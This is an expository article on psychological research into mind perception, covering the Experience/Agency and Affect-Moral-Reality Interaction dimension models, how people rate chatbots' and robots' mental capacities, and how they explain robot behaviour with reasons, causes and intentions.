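# Bertram Malle on mind perception: how people attribute minds to robots and AI

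## What mind perception is and how it came to be measured

Bertram Malle is a psychologist who has been a professor at Brown University since 2008. He mostly studies how people infer one another's intentions and other mental states, and how they make moral judgments such as blame. Increasingly, he also studies which mental capacities people ascribe to robots and AI systems, how they explain what these machines do, and whether they hold the machines responsible.

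Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for judging which mental capacities another being has, such as feeling pain, planning or remembering, and to what degree. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, apply the term both to anthropomorphism, where people attribute humanlike qualities to something that is not human, and to dehumanization, where they deny such capacities to other humans. "Perception" is a loose word for this, since researchers mostly collect answers on rating scales.

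Anyone who studies mind perception in machines must separate three questions: which capacities people group together, how much of each capacity they grant a given machine, and whether the machine in fact has a mind. Capacities that people group together belong to the same dimension of mind perception. Fear and pain do, for example, if people who think a robot can feel fear nearly always think it can feel pain, and people who think it can't feel fear also think it can't feel pain. Answering one question does not settle the others. If everyone halved all their ratings of a robot, the correlations between the ratings, and therefore the groupings, would stay the same.

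Recent studies find that people rate AI low on mind, especially on the capacity to feel. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, surveyed passers-by at fairs, shopping venues and a museum. On a scale from 1 to 7, AI in general averaged 4.24 for capacities to do things, such as planning and remembering, and 2.31 for capacities to feel, such as pain and joy. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems alongside animals, people and objects. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity to feel pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's.

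None of this is evidence about whether ChatGPT feels anything. People can treat a thing as having a mind without believing that it has one. Theriault and Young (2014), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, note that we may think of a car as having a mind of its own while understanding that real mental states might require a brain. Some thinkers tie perceived and actual minds more closely. Alan Turing, for example, held that a computer has a mind if a perceiver cannot tell it from a human. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) open *Dimensions of Mind Perception* with Turing's view, then set the dispute aside and measure how people attribute minds. Nearly all later work on the subject, including Malle's, starts from their study.

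### The 2007 survey

Researchers had generally assumed that people see minds along a single scale, from less mind to more. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, psychologists at Harvard, tested this assumption with a survey on a website, collecting 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people. The respondents came mostly through links on other psychology sites. Their average age was 30, and most were women, white and Christian.

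The survey presented 13 characters, each with a photo and a short description. Seven were living human forms: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. According to its description, Kismet was a "sociable" robot that perceived social signals by sight and sound and responded with its gaze, facial expression, posture and vocal babbles.

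Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities. A respondent who picked the survey on pain, for example, compared all 78 possible pairs of characters and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain, or whether both were equally capable. Each character appeared in 12 of the pairs, and Gray and colleagues averaged those comparisons across everyone who took the survey to get the character's score for that capacity. This produced a table with 13 rows, one for each character, and 18 columns, one for each capacity.

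### How two dimensions came out of 18 capacities

Two columns of such a table correlate when the same characters score high in both. Reconstructed from the published results, the correlation was about 0.95 between hunger and fear, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, but only about 0.3 between hunger and self-control. With 18 columns there are 153 such correlations, too many to take in by eye.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that reduces many correlated ratings to a few components. Each component is a weighted sum of the columns, which gives each character one new score in place of the 18 old ones. With the overall size of the weights fixed, PCA chooses them so that the characters' scores on the first component have the largest possible variance, or spread. The next component must be uncorrelated with the first and accounts for as much of the remaining variance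 as possible. If the columns largely repeat one another, a couple of components will account for nearly all the variance.

An eigenvalue measures how much variance a component explains. When the 18 capacities are put on a common scale, each contributes one unit of variance, for a total of 18. The largest eigenvalue in the 2007 data was 15.85, or 88 percent of the total, and the next was 1.46, or 8 percent. The other components all had eigenvalues below 1, so each explained less variance than a single capacity contributes, and the researchers followed a common rule of thumb and dropped them.

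They then rotated the two components they had kept. Rotation turns the axes, here at a fixed right angle, until each capacity lies as close as possible to one axis and far from the other. It changes nothing in the data and makes the result easier to interpret. What one reads off afterwards are the loadings. When components are uncorrelated, as these were, a loading is simply the correlation between one capacity and one component. Gray and colleagues named the components Experience and Agency, and published the loadings of every capacity on both. Here the capacities run from those that lean most towards Experience to those that lean most towards Agency, and the last column gives the first loading minus the second:

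| Capacity | Experience | Agency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 | +.82 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 | +.62 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 | +.48 |
| Pleasure | .85 | .51 | +.34 |
| Rage | .78 | .58 | +.20 |
| Desire | .76 | .64 | +.12 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 | +.07 |
| Embarrassment | .70 | .65 | +.05 |
| Personality | .72 | .68 | +.04 |
| Pride | .71 | .69 | +.02 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 | +.02 |
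| Thought | .68 | .73 | −.05 |
| Communication | .66 | .74 | −.08 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 | −.27 |
| Emotion recognition | .54 | .83 | −.29 |
| Memory | .33 | .91 | −.58 |
| Morality | .35 | .93 | −.58 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 | −.79 |

Squaring a capacity's loading on a component gives the share of the capacity's variance that the component accounts for. For hunger, Experience accounts for 94 percent and Agency for 2 percent.

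The article attaches the figures of 88 and 8 percent to Experience and Agency, but these are the shares of variance before rotation. Based on the squared loadings in the table, each component accounts for about 48 percent after rotation. Before rotation, a single component running roughly from less mind to more captured most of the differences among the 13 characters. The old assumption of one scale therefore had some basis, and Tzelios and colleagues have since defended it with new data.

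Still, a single scale would not capture how respondents saw some characters. They placed normal adults high on both dimensions and the dead woman low on both, but they saw the infant as having plenty of Experience and little Agency, and God as the reverse. The robot Kismet's Experience was about the same as the dead woman's, but its Agency, as Ladak and colleagues describe the result, fell between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old girl's. Republicans gave Kismet less Agency than Democrats did, but that difference could be due to chance. It comes from a set of 234 group comparisons, of which 23 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 12.

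### Moral agents and moral patients

In six further surveys, respondents compared pairs of the same characters on personal judgments. Four of these were which character they liked more, which they would save from destruction, which they would rather make happy, and which was more likely to have a soul. Average answers to these four correlated with both Agency and Experience, at between 0.38 and 0.72. The other two judgments each correlated strongly with only one dimension. When respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death, they tended to think the one with more Agency deserved more punishment (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience). When they imagined having to harm one of the two, they tended to find it more painful to harm the one with more Experience (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency).

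Gray and colleagues connected this split with a distinction they trace to Aristotle, between moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and whose interests count morally. An adult human is both, while an infant is a patient but not much of an agent. The researchers proposed that people treat a being as a moral agent when they perceive Agency in it, and as a moral patient when they perceive Experience in it. In the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray gave the example of the man in the vegetative state, saying that if we think he has feelings, it seems wrong to pull the plug.

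Under this proposal, a robot with Kismet's profile would be open to some blame but would have hardly any claim to protection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise states that attributing competence or agency to a present-day system does not automatically imply that it has experiences, welfare or the standing of a moral patient.

The evidence for the proposal was thin in 2007. Correlations across 13 characters cannot show that people would treat a robot differently if they came to see more mind in it. Later experimenters set out to test this. Part of the correlation between Agency and punishment may also come from the survey's wording. One of the seven Agency capacities is morality, defined in the survey as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, so it is unsurprising that respondents found a character with that ability more deserving of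 punishment for a death than one without it.

### Objections to the method

The analysis used a table of 13 observations for 18 variables. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016) point out in *Varieties of experience* that guidelines for this kind of statistics call for many more observations than variables. The 13 observations were also not independent, since each time a respondent puts the dog above the robot, one score goes up and the other goes down. Weisman and her coauthors conclude that such a table could hardly have yielded much more than one dimension, and that the study therefore does not settle whether there are more than two. They cite the 88 percent in support, which is the share before rotation, but their argument from the size of the table does not depend on it.

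A year later the same three psychologists raised a more basic objection. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argued that the 2007 survey showed how people compare beings but left open how they divide up mental life. Most respondents had considered only one capacity, so someone who ranked the characters by pain never had to think about joy. The averages for joy and pain may well rank the characters in much the same order even if no one regards the two as related. The psychologists did not dispute the result itself. When they repeated the survey with 248 adults, they again found two dimensions much like Experience and Agency, and they also found two with 549 adults and a list of 40 capacities. But a different structure appeared when each participant rated all 40 capacities for only one or two characters.

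None of the 18 surveys asked about seeing, hearing or any other sense, an omission that matters for robots in particular. Respondents read that Kismet takes in signals by sight and sound, but they had no way to rate it on those abilities. When Weisman and colleagues included such items, participants were quite willing to say that a robot can see things and sense temperatures. If the 2007 list had included them, Kismet might not have been placed so close to the dead woman.

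Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, focuses on the loadings and points out that several capacities in the middle of the table belong to both components almost equally. Consciousness, for example, counts as an Experience capacity because it loads .71 on Experience and .69 on Agency. When Weisman and her coauthors repeated the study, pride, embarrassment, personality and rage all moved to Agency. So a researcher cannot tell from an Experience score whether people think a chatbot is conscious. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, also recovered two components from the 2007 items, with 63 and 12 percent of the variance, but by Malle's reading the same capacities again fell between the two.

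Malle also objects that Agency combines different kinds of capacity. Planning and self-control are clearly about acting, but memory, morality and emotion recognition are less clearly so. Among the 13 characters these capacities rise and fall together, perhaps because an adult human has all of them and a frog has few. They need not do so for machines, since people can easily think that a robot remembers everything but has no idea of right and wrong. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* offers some evidence that people do think this way. The researchers asked participants about a robot using the 2007 capacities, and in the first experiment the analysis gave three components, with morality and the understanding of emotions separate from agency. The evidence is mixed, though, because the familiar two components returned when the researchers limited the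 analysis to two, and appeared again in the second experiment.

Many researchers now get around these problems by asking only a few questions. Both Ladak and colleagues and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, measure agency with one question about making plans and one about self-control, and experience with one question about pain and one about pleasure. Those four capacities load more clearly than consciousness or thought, but a questionnaire this short leaves out memory, perception and knowing right from wrong. Malle instead wrote several items for every kind of capacity he could identify, and found three dimensions, which he calls Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction.

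## How many dimensions Malle found, and why others count differently

Malle reworked the 2007 list into 28 items. He dropped personality, consciousness and embarrassment, which had loaded about equally on both components, and split the vague item "thought" into believing, knowing, deliberating and reasoning. Morality became four items: having obligations, having values, deserving praise or blame, and deserving punishment. He also added capacities such as seeing or hearing, choosing freely and imitating others.

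In his first study, 148 undergraduates at a private American university gave usable ratings. Each student rated one of 16 agents on all 28 capacities, from 0 ("Definitely NOT true") to 7 ("Definitely true"). The agents included a human adult, a rabbit, a city council, a large company and "the most advanced robot in 2050".

Malle needed nonhuman agents because nearly everyone gives a human adult the highest rating on every mental capacity, and ratings that do not vary cannot correlate. He considers robots especially useful because the nature of their minds is still an open question, and he compares them to a screen onto which people project their general idea of a mind. Someone who has no facts about whether a robot in 2050 could feel shame has to rely on their beliefs about which other capacities accompany shame.

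### Why parallel analysis gives three

Gray and colleagues had followed Kaiser's rule, a rule of thumb that keeps components with eigenvalues above 1. Applied to Malle's data, it keeps four components. The fourth has an eigenvalue of 1.04, which is only 3.7 percent of the total variance of 28.

Kaiser's rule doesn't account for chance. If the 28 capacities were completely uncorrelated in the population, every population eigenvalue would be exactly 1. In a sample, some of the capacities would still correlate slightly by chance, and PCA would group these chance correlations into components. Since the eigenvalues must add up to 28, some would be above 1 and others below.

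Parallel analysis estimates how large such accidental components get. The researcher shuffles each column of the ratings table separately, so that one person's rating for hunger sits next to someone else's rating for pain. This keeps the same set of ratings for each capacity but destroys any real connection between capacities. The researcher then runs PCA on the shuffled table and repeats the process hundreds of times to learn how large the first, second and later eigenvalues typically are in shuffled data. The researcher keeps a component from the original data only if its eigenvalue is at least as large as that of its shuffled counterpart.

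For 148 people and 28 capacities, a rough calculation puts the fourth eigenvalue of shuffled data at about 1.6. The fourth eigenvalue in Malle's data is far below that, so parallel analysis keeps three components. Malle reports that together they explain 67.3 percent of the variance, but the separate shares he lists (25.1, 22.7 and 15.6 percent) add up to 63.4 percent.

### Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction

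Affect covers hunger, pain, anger and joy, and closely resembles Experience. Moral and Mental Regulation combines moral capacities, such as having values and feeling shame, with control over one's own thinking, such as deliberating, choosing and planning. Reality Interaction includes perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. These three dimensions make up the A-M-R model.

Agency therefore split in two. Morality, planning and emotion recognition (which Malle reworded as empathy) fell under Moral and Mental Regulation, while memory and communication fell under Reality Interaction. This affects how to read other surveys. For example, Banks and Li's score for AI's capacities to do things averages planning with remembering, so a machine that people rate high on memory and low on planning could get the same score as one they rate the other way round.

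The two parts of the old Agency dimension are still related, in that people who grant an agent more of one tend to grant it more of the other. Malle also tried oblique rotation, which allows components to correlate. Moral and Mental Regulation then correlated with Reality Interaction at 0.42 in the first study and between 0.26 and 0.48 in the later ones.

Critics of PCA in personality research complain that it only shows which words have similar meanings, such as "outgoing" and "sociable". Malle replies that his dimensions capture functions of the mind. Deliberating and deserving praise mean different things, but both have to do with regulating behaviour. Similarly, perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating are all steps in dealing with the world. The reply is more convincing for these two dimensions than for Affect, where hunger, thirst and the need for sleep are already close in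 meaning.

In the second study, Malle expanded the list to 54 capacities and asked about an average adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home care robot. He analysed answers from 415 people recruited online. Kaiser's rule now suggested five components, but parallel analysis again suggested three, which were recognisably the same as in the first study. Affect included loving people and having relationships. Moral and Mental Regulation included understanding other people's minds, which later led Malle to suggest that "Moral & Social Cognition" might be a better name.

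### What people want in a robot

Malle found five dimensions when he asked people which capacities they would like a robot to have. In an earlier paper, *What Kind of Mind Do I Want in My Robot?*, Malle and Thapa Magar (2017) were trying to develop a measure of desired capacities and reported four dimensions. When Malle later reanalysed those data by the criteria of his 2019 studies, he found better support for three.

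According to *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots across different application domains* (2025), people in the 2017 study generally wanted logical robots that had no emotions but could have empathy, whether for the home, nursing or the military. The 2025 study found something similar among 271 Swedish speakers, most of them aged 18 to 25. On a scale from 0 to 100, average desire for agency was between 69 and 76 for five kinds of robot and 58.5 for a cleaning robot. Average desire for experience was between 25 and 29, except for a companion robot, at 41.6. One participant did not expect robots to feel pain but wanted them to understand it. Since the researchers chose their 12 capacities to represent agency and experience, their results can't show how many dimensions there are.

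In the 2019 paper, Malle first asked samples of 100 and 99 people what they would want in the most advanced home robot they could imagine. Parallel analysis supported three or four components in one sample and two or three in the other. Malle chose three both times because the alternatives were harder to interpret. But Affect now contained only negative feelings, while positive and social emotions were grouped with the moral capacities, perhaps because people who want a friendly robot do not also want one that suffers.

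In the last study, 304 of the 463 participants rated the capacities that an adult, a two-year-old, a home robot or a military robot has, and their answers produced the usual three dimensions. The other 159 said which capacities they would like a home or military robot to have, and their answers produced five dimensions. Affect split into negative feelings (anger, stress, pain) and positive social ones (happiness, gratitude, friendship), Moral and Mental Regulation split into moral competence and social cognition, and Reality Interaction remained a single dimension.

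The evidence for five dimensions is weaker than the evidence for three. Parallel analysis suggested three components here too, but Malle set this result aside because those three mixed items that had belonged to different dimensions in his other studies. Some items were still mixed with four components, but with five they fell into groups he could name. He had some statistical grounds for going beyond three, since a plot of the eigenvalues showed the fourth and fifth clearly above the lower ones, but the same plot suggested six components and Kaiser's rule suggested eight. Researchers commonly choose components by their meaning, but Malle had used parallel analysis to rule out a fourth component in the first study, citing research that found it the best criterion. The five dimensions also come from a single sample of 159 people, and they did not appear in the two earlier samples who said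 what they wanted in a robot. Malle describes this as the only case so far in which all five appear.

The last study is also a weaker test of the three dimensions than it seems. To prepare for it, Malle compared 62 capacities across his own and other researchers' data, and favoured those that had repeatedly loaded on one of his three components and only weakly on the other two. A list of 42 capacities chosen this way will tend to produce the same three components again. The first two studies are better evidence because he wrote their items before he had this criterion.

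Malle made a 20-item questionnaire from the 42 items by taking the four best for each of the five components. Researchers can score it as five scales, or as three by merging the two kinds of affect and merging moral competence with social cognition. It is only two items longer than the 2007 list. Its loadings are clean, but Malle calculated them from the same answers he used to choose the items, so they need checking in a new sample.

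### A concept of mind, or differences between agents?

Malle combined the ratings of all agents in one table and ignored which agent each person had rated. The covariance of two capacities, which is their correlation before standardising, then has two sources:

covariance in the combined table = average covariance within each agent + covariance between the agents' average ratings

For hunger and pain, the first part depends on whether people who think a robot can be hungry also tend to think it can feel pain. The second depends on whether agents with high average ratings for hunger also have them for pain. Suppose everyone gave a human 7 for both hunger and guilt, and everyone gave a robot 0 for both. The two capacities would correlate perfectly in the combined table, but only because humans and robots differ, so the correlation wouldn't show that anyone sees a connection between hunger and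 guilt.

Weisman and colleagues had raised a similar objection to the 2007 survey, and their own results show how the problem can persist. In their first three studies, people rated a beetle, a robot or both on 40 capacities. The ability to do computations loaded between −0.73 and −0.79 on the factor (much the same as a component) that contained hunger and pain. Participants thought beetles get hungry and robots compute; they are unlikely to have thought that hunger rules out arithmetic. When the researchers used 21 targets, from a stapler to an adult, the loading weakened to −0.40.

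Malle pools data from different agents because he regards the differences between agents as meaningful variation. Weisman and her coauthors give another reason. They originally planned to analyse the beetle and the robot separately, but came to regard this plan as "fundamentally flawed", because within a single target only the capacities that people disagree about can form a factor. If everyone agrees that a robot cannot feel nauseated, nausea drops out of the analysis, however closely people associate it with hunger.

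They ran the separate analyses anyway. The most reliable result was that people distinguished emotions from perception, which fits Malle's separation of Affect from Reality Interaction. This result is less useful for judging the boundary around Moral and Mental Regulation. Repeating the check on Malle's first study would be difficult because only about nine people rated each agent.

### Where the different counts come from

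The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Capacities | Beings or things rated | What the researchers analysed | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 18 | 13 | Averages for each character | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues | 40 | 2 or 21 | Individual ratings | 3 |
| Malle, capacities that agents have | 28, 54 or 42 | 16 or 4 | Individual ratings | 3 |
| Tzelios and colleagues | 6 or 9 | 40 or 43 | Averages for each being or thing | 1 |

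Weisman and her coauthors call their three factors body, heart and mind. Malle matches these with his Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction. He objects to the name "body" because nearly half of that factor's strongest items are feelings such as fear and calm, and to "heart" because that factor includes moral capacities and self-restraint. Weisman and her coauthors already describe the heart factor as covering what a social partner and moral agent needs, so they and Malle disagree more about the factors' names than about what the factors contain.

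Some of the remaining difference comes from the targets. When people rated only a beetle or a robot, joy loaded more on heart than on body (0.68 against 0.53 in the first study). With 21 targets, including a dog, an elephant and a chimpanzee, it loaded more on body (0.72 against 0.51), close to Malle's placement. Love shifted the same way, but guilt stayed with heart. Probably people accept that a dog feels joy and love but doubt that it feels guilt.

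It is harder to explain why some studies find two dimensions and others three. Weisman and her coauthors attribute the difference to the task, because comparing pairs of characters gave two dimensions even with their own 40 capacities. The list of capacities therefore can't be the whole explanation. But they changed the statistics along with the task. For the pairwise comparisons they averaged the answers into a table with 13 rows, as Gray and colleagues had done, while for their three-factor studies they analysed each person's ratings. Either change could have produced the two dimensions. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (McMurtrie, 2023) also found two, using a scale of mental capacities with 181 people and several criteria for the number of factors.

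The count also depends on what participants are asked. In *How Does the Mind Grow?*, adults in six countries said when they think various capacities first emerge as a person develops. Their answers formed two dimensions, with seeing, hunger and pain together in the earlier one. In Malle's studies, seeing and hunger belong to different dimensions. A baby can do both, but people readily imagine a robot that can see without feeling hunger.

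Tzelios and colleagues had each student rate at least 40 beings and things, including rocks and chairs. A single component explained between 80 and 85 percent of the variance in each of their four studies, and nearly all of the nine methods they used to choose the number of components indicated one. The result was the same whether students rated one being on every capacity before moving on to the next being, or rated every being on one capacity before moving on to the next capacity. This seems to count against Weisman's explanation, but the researchers averaged the ratings across students in both cases, so disagreements between individuals could not affect the result.

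Their choice of items and targets also favours a single dimension. The analysis can hardly find a component for capacities that few or no items cover, and three of the four studies used only six items. Tzelios and her coauthors acknowledge that more capacities might change the result. Including both rocks and adults also makes the overall difference between having a mind and having none very large. One scale may be enough to rank a rock, a dog and an adult, but it would miss much of how people think a robot differs from a cat.

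Nearly all of this research used participants from rich Western countries. In 2021 Weisman and colleagues studied 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, asking about 23 capacities. In all five countries, both adults and children separated thinking and perceiving from bodily sensations. The samples differed over social and emotional capacities, which formed a third group in some and were grouped with bodily sensations or with thinking and perceiving in others. Adults in Ghana and Vanuatu grouped emotions with perception and thought.

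Malle (2021), in *What the mind is*, saw this as compelling evidence that some features of how people understand the mind are universal, but noted that the 23 capacities left out morality and social cognition. He suggested that this omission might explain why emotion and cognition merged in Ghana and Vanuatu, since the two may have seemed similar without moral capacities to contrast them with. Repeating the study with moral capacities added could test whether emotion and cognition then separate. The explanation is incomplete, however, because the American participants rated the same 23 capacities and kept emotion separate. The omission may have made the merger possible, but something else must explain why it appeared only in some countries.

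### How much mind people grant chatbots

The number of dimensions does not determine how high a chatbot scores on any of them. According to Metzgar's summary in *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that two thirds of American adults were willing to attribute some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that frequent users attributed more. This need not conflict with the rock-level ratings for pleasure and pain that Ladak and colleagues found, because someone who attributes a trace of consciousness to ChatGPT counts fully towards the two thirds but hardly raises an average rating. A person can also think ChatGPT is conscious without thinking it feels pain.

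People seem to judge chatbots' thinking and feeling separately. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish attributions of experience from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a wide gap between the two among 529 people, who rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

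Appearance affects these levels too, at least for robots. Malle's talk *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines* presented data from 510 people who each rated one of 24 robots. Robots that looked more human tended to score higher on all three of his dimensions, with correlations of 0.60 for Affect, 0.52 for social and moral capacities and 0.49 for Reality Interaction. A chatbot usually has no body, so people must judge it by what it writes and what they hear about it.

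Brief contact may be enough to raise the ratings, according to the preprint *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), though the increase depended on how prone a person is to anthropomorphise. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) examined the effects of exposure and individual differences again in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*. Despite the 2026 date, much of this evidence probably concerns people's reactions to systems far less capable than today's, because Jacobs, in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, describes eleven experiments on attributing minds to AI that he ran between 2020 and 2024.

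What people hear about chatbots can also affect how they rate them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos lasted under five minutes and presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated the models on 40 capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, while the machine and tool videos did not change the ratings. The researchers found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people.

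An earlier report on this research, *Portraying large language models as machines, tools or companions*, divided the capacities into Weisman's three groups and found that people granted language models most of the mind capacities, fewer of the heart ones and fewest of the body ones. This ranking takes the three groups as given, so it is not further evidence for them. Stone also varied whether a news story described language models with humanlike or computational metaphors, and found no effect on the ratings. The metaphors in a news story may influence people less than a video devoted to presenting the system as a companion.

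## How people explain what a robot does: intentions, beliefs and desires

Researchers can study what mind people see in a robot by asking them to rate its capacities or by looking at how they explain what it does. If a home robot turns off the oven and its owner says it did so "because it thought the food was ready", the owner has attributed a belief to it without being asked whether robots have beliefs. Malle was already studying such explanations two decades before he published his dimensions of mind perception, though at first only for human behaviour. In his theory, a person explaining behaviour makes a series of choices, beginning with whether the behaviour was intentional.

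### When people call an action intentional

*People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) describes three studies that Malle and Joshua Knobe ran to find out what people mean by "intentional". In the first, people read descriptions of 20 behaviours and largely agreed about which were intentional, whether or not the instructions defined the term. In the second, people's own definitions regularly mentioned four things: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the behaviour will lead to it, an intention to perform the behaviour, and awareness of performing it.

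The third study added skill. Someone who wants a flipped penny to land on heads and tries to make it do so has the intention, but participants said that he got heads intentionally only if they had good evidence that he had learned how to.

On this account, an owner who thinks the robot turned off the oven on purpose would see all five components in the robot. These include awareness, by which Malle and Knobe meant only that the agent knows what it is doing while doing it. People may find it easy to suppose that a robot keeps track of its own movements, even though awareness might seem the hardest component to attribute to a machine.

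### Causes, reasons and what lies behind reasons

People look for different kinds of explanation depending on whether they judge a behaviour to be intentional. For unintentional behaviour they look for a cause, such as a slippery floor. For intentional behaviour they mostly give reason explanations, which cite the beliefs or desires in light of which the agent chose to act. Less often they give a causal history explanation, which cites what lay behind those reasons, such as upbringing or personality. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science for AI researchers, includes another kind of explanation from Malle's later work, the enabling factor, which explains how the agent managed to do what it intended rather than why it intended it.

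Someone who gives a reason also chooses between a belief and a desire, and between stating it with a mental verb such as "thought" or "wanted" (a marked reason) and leaving the verb out (an unmarked one). Here are all the options for the robot and the oven:

| Kind of explanation | The robot turned off the oven... |
|---|---|
| Cause (the behaviour was unintentional) | because its arm knocked against the switch |
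| Desire, marked | because it wanted to save electricity |
| Desire, unmarked | to save electricity |
| Belief, marked | because it thought the food was ready |
| Belief, unmarked | because the food was ready |
| Causal history | because its makers programmed it to be careful |
| Enabling factor | because its gripper can turn knobs |

Malle tested the link between intentionality and explanation by showing 20 behaviours to two groups of students. One group rated how intentional each behaviour was, and the other explained it. Four coders sorted the explanations. The first group's ratings strongly predicted whether the second group would give causes or reasons (a correlation of 0.93). Causal histories made up only 10 percent of the explanations for intentional behaviours.

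The type of explanation people read also affects whether they see a behaviour as intentional. Malle gave participants two ambiguous behaviours, one of them "Vince interrupted his mother", with either a reason or a cause for each. Those who read a reason considered the behaviour intentional, while those who read a cause considered it unintentional. So the way a robot's maker words an explanation could be enough to affect whether people think the robot acted on purpose.

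This broke with attribution theory, then the main psychological theory of explanation, which sorted all explanations into causes in the person and causes in the situation. An explanation like "because the food was ready" is hard to classify this way. It cites the situation, but if the speaker means it as a reason, it also implies that the robot registered that the food was ready and acted on it.

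A mental verb such as "thinks" can signal that the speaker doesn't share the agent's belief, so adding one doesn't necessarily mean the speaker is more convinced that the agent has a mind. In another of Malle's experiments, students read that a man called Jerry explained why his girlfriend had refused dessert. Some read "She thinks she's been gaining weight" and others "She's been gaining weight". The first group rated Jerry as much happier with her weight (5.4 against 2.6), because "she thinks" distanced him from her opinion. Similarly, an owner who says the robot "thought" the food was ready may be hinting that it was still raw. Counting mental verbs is therefore a poor way to measure how much of a mind people attribute to a machine.

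### Comparing explanations of humans and robots

Maartje de Graaf, who studies how people interact with robots, and Malle applied this theory to machines in *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017). They expected people to explain the behavior of autonomous systems with the same framework they use for one another, and concluded that these systems should explain their own actions that way too.

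A fair comparison of how people explain human and robot behaviour needs behaviours that people consider equally intentional in both. Otherwise people might cite fewer reasons for a robot's behaviour only because they think it did less on purpose. In 2018, de Graaf and Malle, from Malle's group at Brown University, published a set of behaviours that people judged similarly for humans and robots, along with some they judged differently. In 2019 they analysed how people explain robot behaviour in their own words. Thellman and de Graaf summarise the result in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. People spontaneously explain robot behaviour with the same tools they use for humans, including beliefs, desires and causal histories, and can also cite a robot's programming.

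Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, had already compared how people explain human and robot behaviour, using ready-made explanations. They gave 90 students in Sweden pictures and one-line descriptions of "Ellis" doing eight things in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated on a seven-point scale how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible seven kinds of cause were, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event and a disposition. These kinds of cause came from a rival model of everyday explanation, so the study doesn't test Malle's categories directly.

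Average intentionality was nearly identical, at 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. The plausibility ratings differed significantly in 12 comparisons, nine of which concerned goals or dispositions. (The researchers count 58 comparisons, although seven causes for eight behaviours make 56.) Students thought dispositions explained the robot's behaviour less well than the woman's, but the Swedish word in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", and they may have been reluctant to say a robot has a personality.

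Students rated a conscious goal as a slightly better explanation when the robot burned the cake than when the woman did (2.3 against 1.4), and a slightly worse one when the robot made a fantastic cake (5.8 against 6.4). Thellman and his coauthors suggest that people may see robots as more malevolent and less helpful. But both differences move the robot's ratings towards the middle of the scale, which would also happen if some students were unsure what to make of a robot that bakes.

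The data on agreement fit this second reading. The researchers report agreement of 0.99 about the woman's intentionality and 0.97 about the robot's, and conclude that people were highly confident about both. But these figures describe averages over more than 40 students, which are much steadier than individual answers. A rough calculation puts the agreement between any two students at about 0.7 for the woman and 0.4 for the robot. So although the students as a group treated the robot much like a person, they differed from each other a good deal more about the robot than about the woman.

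The wider literature is also mixed. *Mental state attribution to robots*, a 2022 review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, covers 155 studies that used many kinds of measure. Most of the research found that people attribute mental states more readily to humans than to robots, but some studies found little difference.

### Purposes, sensors and programs

People also use purposes to explain machines that look nothing like a person. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 Americans short traffic animations. For each scene, the participants described in writing what a blue car did, explained why it chose those actions to reach its goal and what influenced it, and said what would have to change for it to act differently. Another 382 people then rated the 986 responses that went beyond description.

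The raters preferred explanations that mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. The extent to which an explanation did this was the best predictor of its rated quality, ahead of references to other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. Yet asking people for purposes worked no better than asking for influences. Both requests produced slightly better explanations than asking what would have to change, by almost the same margin. A likely reason is that people mix the types. Nearly three quarters of the responses contained more than one type. For example, someone who writes that pedestrians influenced the car often adds that it stopped to let them cross.

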